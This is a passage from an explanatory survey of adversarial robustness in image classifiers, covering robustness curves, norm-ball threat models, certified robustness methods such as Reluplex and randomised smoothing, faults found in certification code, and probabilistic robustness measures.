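Plotting this share against ε gives the robustness-perturbation curve. It starts at clean accuracy when ε = 0 and drops each time ε reaches the size of another input's smallest fooling perturbation.

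Suppose two models, P and Q, each classify the same five images, and their smallest fooling distances, in units of 1/255, are:

- Model P: 0, 1, 3, 10 and 16
- Model Q: 0, 5, 6, 7 and 7

Each model gets one unaltered image wrong, so both have 80% clean accuracy. Counting the distances above each budget gives their worst-case accuracies:

| Budget ε | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
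| 1/255 | 60% | 80% |
| 4/255 | 40% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 40% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 0% |

At 4/255, model Q is twice as accurate as model P, but at 8/255 model Q gets every image wrong while model P still gets two right. A paper that reported accuracy at only one of these budgets could make either model look clearly better, depending on the budget.

The area under the curve equals the mean distance. Each image adds one fifth to the height of the curve from ε = 0 up to its distance, and so adds one fifth of that distance to the area. For model P, the curve is at 80% for a width of 1, 60% for a width of 2, 40% for a width of 7 and 20% for a width of 6. The area is 0.8 + 1.2 + 2.8 + 1.2 = 6, which is the mean of the five distances. Model Q has a mean of 5, so model P is more robust by this measure.

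The median, which is the budget at which the curve drops past 50%, is better for model Q (6/255) than for model P (3/255). Bastani and colleagues' two summaries also rank the models in opposite orders, because model P fails on fewer images but attackers need much smaller changes where it fails. At ε = 8/255, with misclassified images given a distance of zero, model P has an adversarial frequency of 60% and a severity of 1.3/255, while model Q has a frequency of 100% and a severity of 5/255.

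The mean distance and the accuracy at one budget limit each other, but neither determines the other. Inputs that remain correct at ε have distances above ε, so worst-case accuracy can't exceed the mean distance divided by ε. With a mean of 6/255, at most 75% of inputs can remain correct at a budget of 8/255. When ε is smaller than the mean, the bound is above 100% and doesn't restrict the accuracy.

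The mean can also be infinite, which makes it useless. A classifier that labels every image "7" is right on about 10% of MNIST digits, and no perturbation can fool it on those, so their distances and the mean over the test set are infinite. The curve for this classifier is still correct, a flat line at about 10%.

### Why the curve can never rise

If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, the ball of radius ε₁ lies inside the ball of radius ε₂, so a classifier that is right everywhere in the larger ball is right everywhere in the smaller one. Worst-case accuracy therefore can't rise as ε grows.

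Carlini and colleagues use this to test attacks. If an attack succeeds less often when it may make larger changes, the attack is flawed, because any small perturbation that worked before is still allowed. The same reasoning applies to any two attackers when one can do everything the other can. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for papers that report higher robustness against the more powerful attacker, for example against one with full access to the model than against one without it.

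At large perturbation budgets, robustness has limits that apply to every model. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same solid grey picture. The classifier has to give that picture a single label, so with ten equally common classes its worst-case accuracy is at most 10%. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so they conclude that nobody can credibly claim a larger median fooling distance.

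### Rankings that change with the budget

Crossing curves are common among real models. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared five small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained in different ways. They estimated worst-case accuracy with PGD, so the true values may be lower:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
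|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the five at 1/255 and last of the four robust methods at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two disjoint sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second set.

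They then checked how 22 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported robustness. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a few budgets, and five for a wide range. When only one budget is reported, a model can also score well because training has pushed its errors just beyond that budget. The curve for one MNIST model trained for ε = 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1, which Risse and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting to the budget.

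*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent comparison of 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Most researchers compare such models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at one budget per norm. For CIFAR-10, the budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Scionis and colleagues recomputed the AutoAttack ranking at ten budgets, using 1,000 images per model.

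On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking across the range of budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all 10 moved at least two places.

These counts include both near-ties and large reversals. At the CIFAR-10 benchmark budget in ℓ∞, the best three models scored 67.8%, 67.8% and 66.5%, a difference of 13 images out of 1,000, so a small change in ε could easily reorder them. By contrast, one model trained for three norms at once trailed another by 11 percentage points at the ℓ2 benchmark budget (59% against 70%) but overtook it at larger budgets. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found just one pair of models whose order reversed only above the benchmark budget. This suggests that much of the reordering in ℓ∞ happens at smaller budgets, since clean accuracy matters more when ε is small.

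To rank models without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area under an ideal curve. For each image, the ideal curve uses the largest fooling distance of any model in the comparison. A score of 100% would mean that no other model did better on any image. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks third at the benchmark's ℓ∞ budget ranks first by this index, with 87.7% against 83.8% for the runner-up.

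The index still depends on which models are compared, and it turns the curve back into one number. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model is stronger at small perturbations or at large ones. The area also weights every budget equally, up to the one at which the ideal curve reaches zero. Some of those budgets may be large enough to change an image's true class, in which case a model shouldn't get credit for keeping the old label. Scionis and colleagues' attacks all use gradients, so the curves can be too high for defences that hide gradients.

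Changing the norm matters at least as much as changing ε. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first by area in ℓ∞ ranks 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. A model trained for ℓ1 ranks first in that norm, third in ℓ0 and ℓ2, and 16th in ℓ∞.

Even linear classifiers behave this way. Suppose a second toy classifier ignores the last two pixels and computes z = 4x₁ − 0.6. On the same image, z is again 0.2, and the attacker has to lower the first pixel by 0.05, a distance of 0.05 in every norm. The two classifiers are equally robust on this image in ℓ∞, but in ℓ1 the original is twice as robust, with a distance of 0.1. *Adversarial Robustness Curves (2019)* calls the choices of ε and norm "somewhat arbitrary".

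### The objection that norm balls match few real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues question whether any norm ball is worth defending. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assume the attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it by at most ε. The usual justification for this limit is that the attacker must avoid notice. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original to people, and as of 2018 they had found no compelling example.

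In the cases they considered, attackers have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want the match and will put up with obvious changes. Spammers compose images from scratch, so they have no original image to stay close to. Malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working. A person who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it without knowing any machine learning.

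Norm balls are also a poor model of stealth. Shifting an image by one pixel looks subtle to a person, but for most images it is a large perturbation in every ℓp norm. An attacker who needs to avoid notice therefore has many options outside the ball.

Defenders of norm balls accept much of this. Mądry and colleagues left broader notions of similarity to future research, and Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, still warns that a norm ball is not "a complete theory of perceptual similarity". In reply to Gilmer and colleagues, defenders rely on Carlini and colleagues' argument that a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

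### Testing the reply

The reply follows from the nesting argument if the realistic attacker can make every change in the ball, knows at least as much about the model, and can start from the same inputs. Worst-case accuracy in the ball is then an upper limit on accuracy against that attacker. The boxing pirate can probably make every change in the ball, since a stream with every pixel altered by 1/255 is still watchable. A vandal with stickers can't, because stickers cover only part of the scene and can't set individual pixels in a camera image.

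The reply can fail badly when attackers know less about the model. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang et al., 2023) considers attackers who can't see a model's weights, send it many queries or train a substitute. They can only build adversarial examples on public models and hope that the examples transfer. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 model against a few attacks of this kind, then tested it against 264, made with 11 algorithms on 24 public models.

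The new model had a clean accuracy of 96.1% and kept 88.6% accuracy against the most successful of the 264 attacks. The best comparable model with ordinary adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 85.3% and kept 68.8% against the same attacks. But PGD with full access to the weights reduced the new model's accuracy to 0%, so it would have failed a norm-ball test even though it was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the other model against these attacks.

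This protection depends heavily on the attacker's limits. When Sitawarin and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image, accuracy fell to 8.8%. They had to add random noise to the inputs to bring it back to about 80%, which lowered clean accuracy to 88.9%. They also say that a well-funded attacker could probably train a private substitute, and that users who receive a copy of the model could extract its weights. Carlini and colleagues would probably count the model as broken, because they assume that attackers know the weights. Their reply holds if the comparison keeps the attacker's knowledge fixed, but it doesn't show that failing against an attacker with full access matters to an owner who can keep the model private.

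Models trained to resist attackers with full access also tend to resist those with less. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested 13 attacks that don't use the target's weights on ImageNet models, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. One of the strongest transfer attacks changed the predictions of an ordinary model 87.39% of the time, but those of an adversarially trained model from 2020 only 2.17%. The nesting argument predicts this, since the weaker attackers were searching the same balls. The result is evidence that norm-ball training has practical value, but not that it helps against changes outside the ball. Attackers can also improve their results by building their examples on public models that are themselves robust, which raised another attack's success rate against the most robust models from 1.26% to 12.55%.

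The reply can also fail when real inputs have to obey rules. A program has to run, for example, and the features that describe network traffic have to be consistent with one another. Many points in a norm ball break such rules, so an attacker could not produce them. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes a method that learns the rules from data and moves each adversarial example to a valid input. In one experiment, enforcing the rules restored model accuracy by 34%, so a real attacker could not have caused some of the failures in the unrestricted test.

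An attacker who follows the rules from the start may still find many failures. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports misclassification rates above 95% for attacks designed to obey the rules. Even when the attacker could control only five randomly chosen features, about half of the attacks succeeded. These findings are compatible with the 34% result, because rules can remove many adversarial examples and still leave enough for an attacker to find. They support the reply as a rule of thumb in settings where the nesting argument doesn't apply.

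Training inside a norm ball protects against realistic attacks, which must obey the domain's rules, in some domains but not others. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained models on unrealistic adversarial examples, which take little compute to generate, and then attacked the models with realistic ones. The training protected botnet traffic detectors well. It gave text classifiers limited protection and malware detectors none, however many unrealistic examples it used. For malware, the unrealistic attacks changed the features in different directions from the realistic attack, and by much less.

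The same experiments show why researchers keep using norm balls anyway. PGD took 0.002 seconds to produce an adversarial example for the malware detector, while the realistic attack, which modifies actual program files, took 45 seconds. At those speeds, attacking 10,000 samples would take 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with the realistic attack.

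## Certified robustness

When an attack fails to fool a model, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate for an input x rules this out, because it is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer at every point within distance ε of x. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certification method produces such a proof.

The proof only rules out a change of prediction, so it doesn't involve the true label. Certified accuracy also requires the prediction on x to be correct, and therefore guarantees correctness under the corrupted-instance criterion.

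Certified accuracy can't exceed worst-case accuracy, because an input counts only if the classifier is proven correct throughout the ball around it. Depending on the method, certified accuracy can be much lower. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact methods, which determine whether a fooling perturbation exists, from conservative ones. A conservative method either proves that none exists or reaches no conclusion, which can happen even when the input is robust.

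For a linear classifier, it is easy to compute exactly the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. This certifies that the prediction is robust for every smaller ε, which for the three-pixel image means any ε below 0.05 in ℓ∞. Certifying neural networks requires more complex methods.

### Exact verification of ReLU networks

Many networks are piecewise linear because their neurons apply the ReLU function, max(0, v), to a weighted sum v of their inputs. A neuron is active if v is positive and inactive otherwise. Fixing which neurons are active makes the whole network a linear function, so standard linear programming software can decide whether the ball contains a fooling point.

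Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network with one input x and two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is the sum of the two, which is |x|. Suppose a classifier returns A when this output is below 0.9 and B otherwise. It returns A for x = 0.3. To certify that answer for ε = 0.5, one has to check every input from −0.2 to 0.8:

- If only the first neuron is active, x is positive and the output is x, which is at most 0.8.
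- If only the second neuron is active, x is negative and the output is −x, which is at most 0.2.
- If neither is active, x is 0 and so is the output. Both can't be active at once.

The output never reaches 0.9, so the certificate holds. The same check would succeed for any ε below 0.6, the true distance to the nearest input labelled B.

With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' algorithm, avoids most of them by delaying the choice between active and inactive. It gives each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them be temporarily inconsistent. The algorithm first adjusts any variable that is outside its permitted range. It then repairs a neuron whose two values are inconsistent. This may push other variables out of range, so it repeats both steps. It splits the problem into an active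 and an inactive case only after repairing the same neuron five times. If the algorithm finds values that satisfy every condition, they describe a fooling input. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no fooling input exists.

In their example, Katz and colleagues asked whether the two-neuron network can output between 0.5 and 1 for an input x between 0 and 1. All variables start at zero. Reluplex raises the output to 0.5, then raises the value leaving the first neuron to match. The value entering that neuron is still 0, so the algorithm raises both that value and x to 0.5. The value entering the second neuron becomes −0.5, which is consistent with that neuron's output of zero. The algorithm has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting any neuron.

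They also proved that deciding whether some input in a given range makes a ReLU network's output satisfy given linear conditions is NP-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so a fast method that works for every network is unlikely to exist. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it. To prove that finding one is hard, they showed how to turn 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a network.

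A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it represents "not r" as 1 − r. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network's output adds up the clauses, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is true. Extra neurons force each input to lie close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

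According to Djilani and colleagues, computing exact worst-case accuracy in a norm ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. They checked one network's robustness around five inputs, at five ℓ∞ radii. Around one input, Reluplex found an adversarial perturbation at radius 0.05 and proved that none exists at 0.025. Around another, it proved robustness at all five radii, but the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

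Those networks have only five inputs. As of 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn. Later verifiers also split the problem into cases, but use quick approximate bounds to discard many of them.

### Bounds on the output

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get such bounds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) describe how it works in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The method gives each pixel a range from its value minus ε to its value plus ε. It then computes a range for every neuron in the first layer, the second, and so on up to the scores. If the bottom of the predicted label's range is higher than the top of every other label's range, the input has a certificate.

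For the two-neuron network with x = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, the steps are:

1. The input lies between −0.2 and 0.8.
2. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.8, and the second's between 0 and 0.2.
3. Their sum lies between 0 and 1.0.

The upper bound of 1.0 is above the threshold of 0.9, so the input gets no certificate, even though the exact method proved it robust. The bound is too high because it adds 0.8, which the first neuron reaches at x = 0.8, to 0.2, which the second reaches at x = −0.2, and no single input produces both values. At ε = 0.4 the upper bound falls to 0.8 and the method succeeds. The largest radius it can certify here is just under 0.45, compared with the true distance of 0.6.

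In deep networks the ranges widen from layer to layer, so interval bounds are of little use unless training keeps them narrow. Certified training keeps them narrow by minimising an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, whereas ordinary adversarial training minimises a lower bound, the loss at a point found by an attack. Melis and colleagues report that networks trained only on upper bounds lose clean accuracy and that adversarially trained networks are hard to certify. The best recent methods therefore combine the two losses. Melis and colleagues' method minimises the interval bound while also training the network to match, on attacked images, the predictions that an adversarially trained "teacher" makes on the clean ones.

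Tighter bounds often make worse training objectives. Melis and colleagues report that networks trained with more precise linear approximations consistently do worse than those trained with plain intervals. According to work they cite, this happens because tighter bounds make the objective less smooth and harder to minimise.

Another kind of bound uses a function's Lipschitz constant K, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of f(x), its answer can't change within a distance |f(x)|/K of x. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on K for the whole network, but that this bound can be far too large.

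In the two-neuron network, each layer of weights can stretch distances by a factor of √2, so the product is 2, while the true constant of |x| is 1. At x = 0.3 the output is 0.6 below the threshold, which gives a certified radius of 0.6/2 = 0.3, half the true distance. Hu and colleagues reduce this gap by building networks from layers that preserve distances, so the product stays at 1.

### Randomised smoothing

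Cohen and colleagues use the network to build a new classifier that is easier to certify, so they do not need to analyse the network itself. Earlier researchers had proposed this method with weaker guarantees. Given any base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the input and returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy copy.

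Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy its most likely label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) = 1.28, Φ⁻¹(pB) = −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

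The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. An attacker who shifts x also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Suppose f returns A on 90% of the original cloud. Of all the classifiers that return A this often, Cohen and colleagues look for the one that returns A least often on the shifted cloud. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, 1.28 standard deviations from x.

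A shift of 0.3, or 0.6 standard deviations, leaves the centre of the cloud 0.68 standard deviations from the boundary, so f still returns A on 75% of the copies. A shift of 0.64 puts the centre on the boundary, where A's share drops to 50%. Any other base classifier with the same pA returns A at least as often, so g must return A for every shift smaller than 0.64. Since f could be the classifier with the flat boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

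The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g. A tiny perturbation may still change the prediction of the base classifier f, so whoever deploys the model has to run g.

The probabilities also have to be estimated by sampling, because nobody can compute them exactly for a neural network. In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They then replaced pA with a lower confidence limit and pB with one minus that limit. If the limit was one half or less, the procedure abstained. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being false, so one could expect up to ten false certificates on a test set of 10,000 inputs. They therefore call the result "approximate" certified accuracy, though they found that correcting for these possible errors made a negligible difference.

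Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower confidence limit on pA is 0.99993, and the formula gives a radius of 3.8σ. A classifier with σ = 0.5 therefore can't get a certified radius above about 1.9, however robust it is. Increasing σ raises this limit, but the added noise makes images harder to classify.

The main advantage of smoothing is that it works with any base classifier, including very large networks. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Prediction needs fewer noisy copies of the image than certification, but the smoothed classifier abstains more often when it uses fewer. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

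### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most published certificates for ImageNet use the ℓ2 norm. The 2026 figures in the table come from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) and are for HyCAS, a method that uses smoothing noise.

| Data | Method | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network, 2024 | 0.141 | 78.1% |
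| CIFAR-10 | HyCAS, 2026 | 0.75 | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 49% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 37% |
| ImageNet | HyCAS, 2026 | 1.5 | 32.7% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 2.0 | 19% |

Clean accuracy has improved more clearly than certified accuracy. The 2019 ImageNet classifiers in the table got between 57% and 67% of unaltered images right, while HyCAS reached 72.3% (and 85.4% on CIFAR-10).

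HyCAS had the highest certified accuracy in its own comparison, but it may not be the best method overall. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models (image generators trained to remove noise) still outperform its own approach on ImageNet, but take 9 to 12 times as long.

Lipschitz networks used to do poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models. Their certificates also hold with certainty, whereas those from smoothing have a small chance of error. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm at the standard budget of 8/255.

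### Local and global robustness

All these figures concern local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every point within ε of x. Global robustness requires this at every possible input, so that no two points within ε of each other get different labels.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2025) point out in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that no useful classifier can be globally robust in this sense. Suppose a classifier gives two images different labels. If the input space is connected, as the space of all images with brightness between 0 and 1 is, we can move from the first image to the second in steps shorter than ε. The label has to change at some step, and the images on either side of that step are less than ε apart. So only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be globally robust on such a space.

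Their example has one feature and five training points. The points at 0, 0.3 and 0.4 have label 0, and those at 0.7 and 1 have label 1. A standard linear method learned a boundary at about 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.0054 away, so the classifier is robust at all five points for any smaller ε. It isn't robust at the boundary itself for any positive ε.

A local certificate is a true statement about one ball around an input, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that have such a certificate. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that no non-constant classifier can be certified robust, and that results from verification competitions, which test samples from existing datasets, are "necessarily incorrect" when they indicate that a network is robust. These conclusions go too far because they rest on a misreading. Izza and Marques-Silva attribute to Cohen and colleagues a definition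 in which the prediction must be constant in "some set" around every input, then read it as requiring the same ε everywhere. The radius in randomised smoothing varies from input to input and shrinks towards zero at the decision boundary, so the theorem doesn't conflict with it.

Izza and Marques-Silva's argument does hold against anyone who treats certified accuracy on a test set as a guarantee for all future inputs. Certified accuracy is only an estimate for inputs drawn from the same distribution, and they point out that the distribution may drift after deployment. An operator can partly address this problem by running the certifier on each new input as it arrives.

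Another reply is to let the model abstain near its boundary. Leino and colleagues (2021) built "globally robust" networks this way, with an extra output that means "no answer". A model is globally robust in this sense if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. In the one-feature example with ε = 0.05, the model could abstain on everything between 0.6446 and 0.7446. No change of 0.05 or less could then turn a 0 into a 1, but the model would no longer classify the training point at 0.7. An attacker can also still push an input into that range, which matters if somebody needs an answer.

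### Whether certificates provide security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates may give users "security theater" instead of protection. Their central point is that a certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct or that the input is unaltered. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but a deployed model receives inputs without labels, so its users can't check whether a certified prediction is correct. An attacker may have already altered an image of a cat so that the model classifies it as a dog. The altered image can also have a certificate, which guarantees the same wrong answer for every nearby image.

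This matters less if the operator knows how far the attacker can move an input. Suppose the attacker can change an image by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.6. The original image lies inside the certified ball, so the model would have given it the same label, and the attack has failed. A successful adversarial example always has a certified radius smaller than the distance the attacker moved it. An operator who accepts only inputs whose certified radius exceeds the attacker's budget therefore rejects every successful attack within that budget. An accepted prediction may still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the attack, and the rule fails against an attacker who exceeds the budget.

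Certificates can also help attackers. An attacker who sees a published radius of 0.6 knows there is no point in searching closer than that. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, but an attacker who has the model's weights could still compute the certificate. Knowing the radius only speeds up the search for adversarial examples that already exist.

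Their objection about norms is harder to answer. A certificate in one norm may guarantee little in another. A colour photograph with 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing all of them by the same small amount t produces a perturbation of ℓ2 size about 388t. An ℓ2 certificate with radius 1.5 therefore covers every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to 1.5/388, or just under 1/255, which is about a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Small rotations and shifts of the image are unlikely to be covered in either norm. The best reply is to certify against the changes that a real attacker would make. Cullen and colleagues mention work that does this for sequences, measuring distance by the number of edits, but most certificates still concern ℓp norms.

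They also accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but worry that words like "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. They base this worry on how papers present certificates and on a comparison to privacy guarantees, not on a study of people who use certified models. Because the concern is about communication, a developer could largely address it by stating the norm, the radius and the share of inputs covered.

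### Faults in certification software

A certificate can also be wrong because of flaws in the program that issues it. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the code that Leino and colleagues released for their globally robust networks and found three ways to make it certify inputs that are not robust.

The most dramatic fault was in the calculation of Lipschitz constants. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ at each step, which made the constants too small for layers with tiny weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues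 found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true worst-case accuracy was at most about 13%.

The code also certified any input whose labels all had equal scores, at any radius, even though such an input lies exactly on the boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent. Finally, if a network had extremely small weights, rounding errors could reduce its Lipschitz constants to zero, in which case the code certified everything.

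Apart from these errors, the design was unsound. It used power iteration to estimate how much each layer can stretch distances. Power iteration approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate too low and the certified radius too large.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that approaches the value from above and calculates with exact fractions. They then proved the code correct in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks such proofs. On networks that nobody had manipulated, the old and new programs nearly agreed:

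| Data | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, verified program | Certified accuracy, original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.41% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 36.17% |

This agreement is the best reason to trust the published figures. The faults matter mainly when someone wants to deceive the certifier, for example by posting a model online with a false claim of robustness. Tobler and colleagues consider the original code good enough for training but recommend a verified program for safety-critical use.

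For now, verified certification works only for simple networks. Tobler and colleagues' program handles fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that most networks add to each weighted sum). Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of only 57.7%. Computing its Lipschitz bounds took 19 hours, but after that, certifying each output took about 8 milliseconds. They cite 78.1% as the best certified accuracy at the same radius from unverified software.

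The proof also assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its results. Katz and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with Reluplex. Their implementation used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its checks to keep the errors small did not guarantee soundness.

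## Average-case and probabilistic robustness

Worst-case accuracy counts an input as an error whether the model fails at one point in a billion of its norm ball or at nearly all of them. Measures based on random perturbations distinguish these cases. They require a probability distribution over perturbations, most often uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball or Gaussian noise, and the choice affects the score. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 models, tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on noisy copies of images that it normally classified correctly. The network stayed correct on 47% of the copies with uniform noise of radius 0.12 and on 31% with Gaussian noise of the same nominal size.

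### Averages and tolerances

Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated the probability that a random perturbation makes a network violate a required property. Wang and colleagues extended this from single inputs to a whole classifier by averaging over the data and counting every wrong label as a failure. One minus their error rate is

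Average accuracy under noise = E[ Pr(h(x + δ) = y) ]

where Pr is the probability over random perturbations δ, and E is the average over inputs x with true labels y. For a general loss, they define the statistically robust risk:

Statistically robust risk = E[ average of loss(x + δ, y) over random δ ]

This is the adversarial risk with an average in place of the maximum.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a tolerance ρ instead. An input counts as an error only if more than a share ρ of its perturbations fool the classifier:

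Probabilistic accuracy at ρ = share of inputs with Pr(h(x + δ) = y) ≥ 1 − ρ

For a general loss, probabilistic robustness replaces the maximum over the ball with the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations. This number is hard to minimise, so the training method minimises an upper bound, the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. Setting ρ to zero almost gives worst-case accuracy, but still ignores failures that have zero probability, such as a failure at a single isolated point.

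For the three-pixel image from the earlier examples, suppose each pixel changes by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. Worst-case accuracy at this budget counts the image as an error, but z falls below zero for only one perturbation in twelve. The image counts as 92% correct in the average accuracy, and it passes the probabilistic test at a tolerance of 10% but not at 5%.

Average accuracy and probabilistic accuracy at tolerance ρ can rank models differently. Suppose one model fails on 5% of the perturbations of every input, and another fails on all perturbations of 5% of inputs and on none of the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 95%. When ρ increases from 0.01 to 0.1, the first model's probabilistic accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, while the second's stays at 95%.

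### The worst shift and a typical random one

Worst-case perturbations can move a linear score much more than random ones. Suppose the score has n features whose weights all have size m. An attacker who may change each feature by ε can move the score by ε·m·n. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by ε·m·√n.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.05, the worst-case shift in the score is about 4.8, and a typical random shift is about 0.09. If the score starts 1 above the decision boundary, an attacker can cross it with a perturbation of about ε/5. Random signs would cross it only with a shift of more than 11 standard deviations, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁸, so no feasible amount of random sampling would find this failure.

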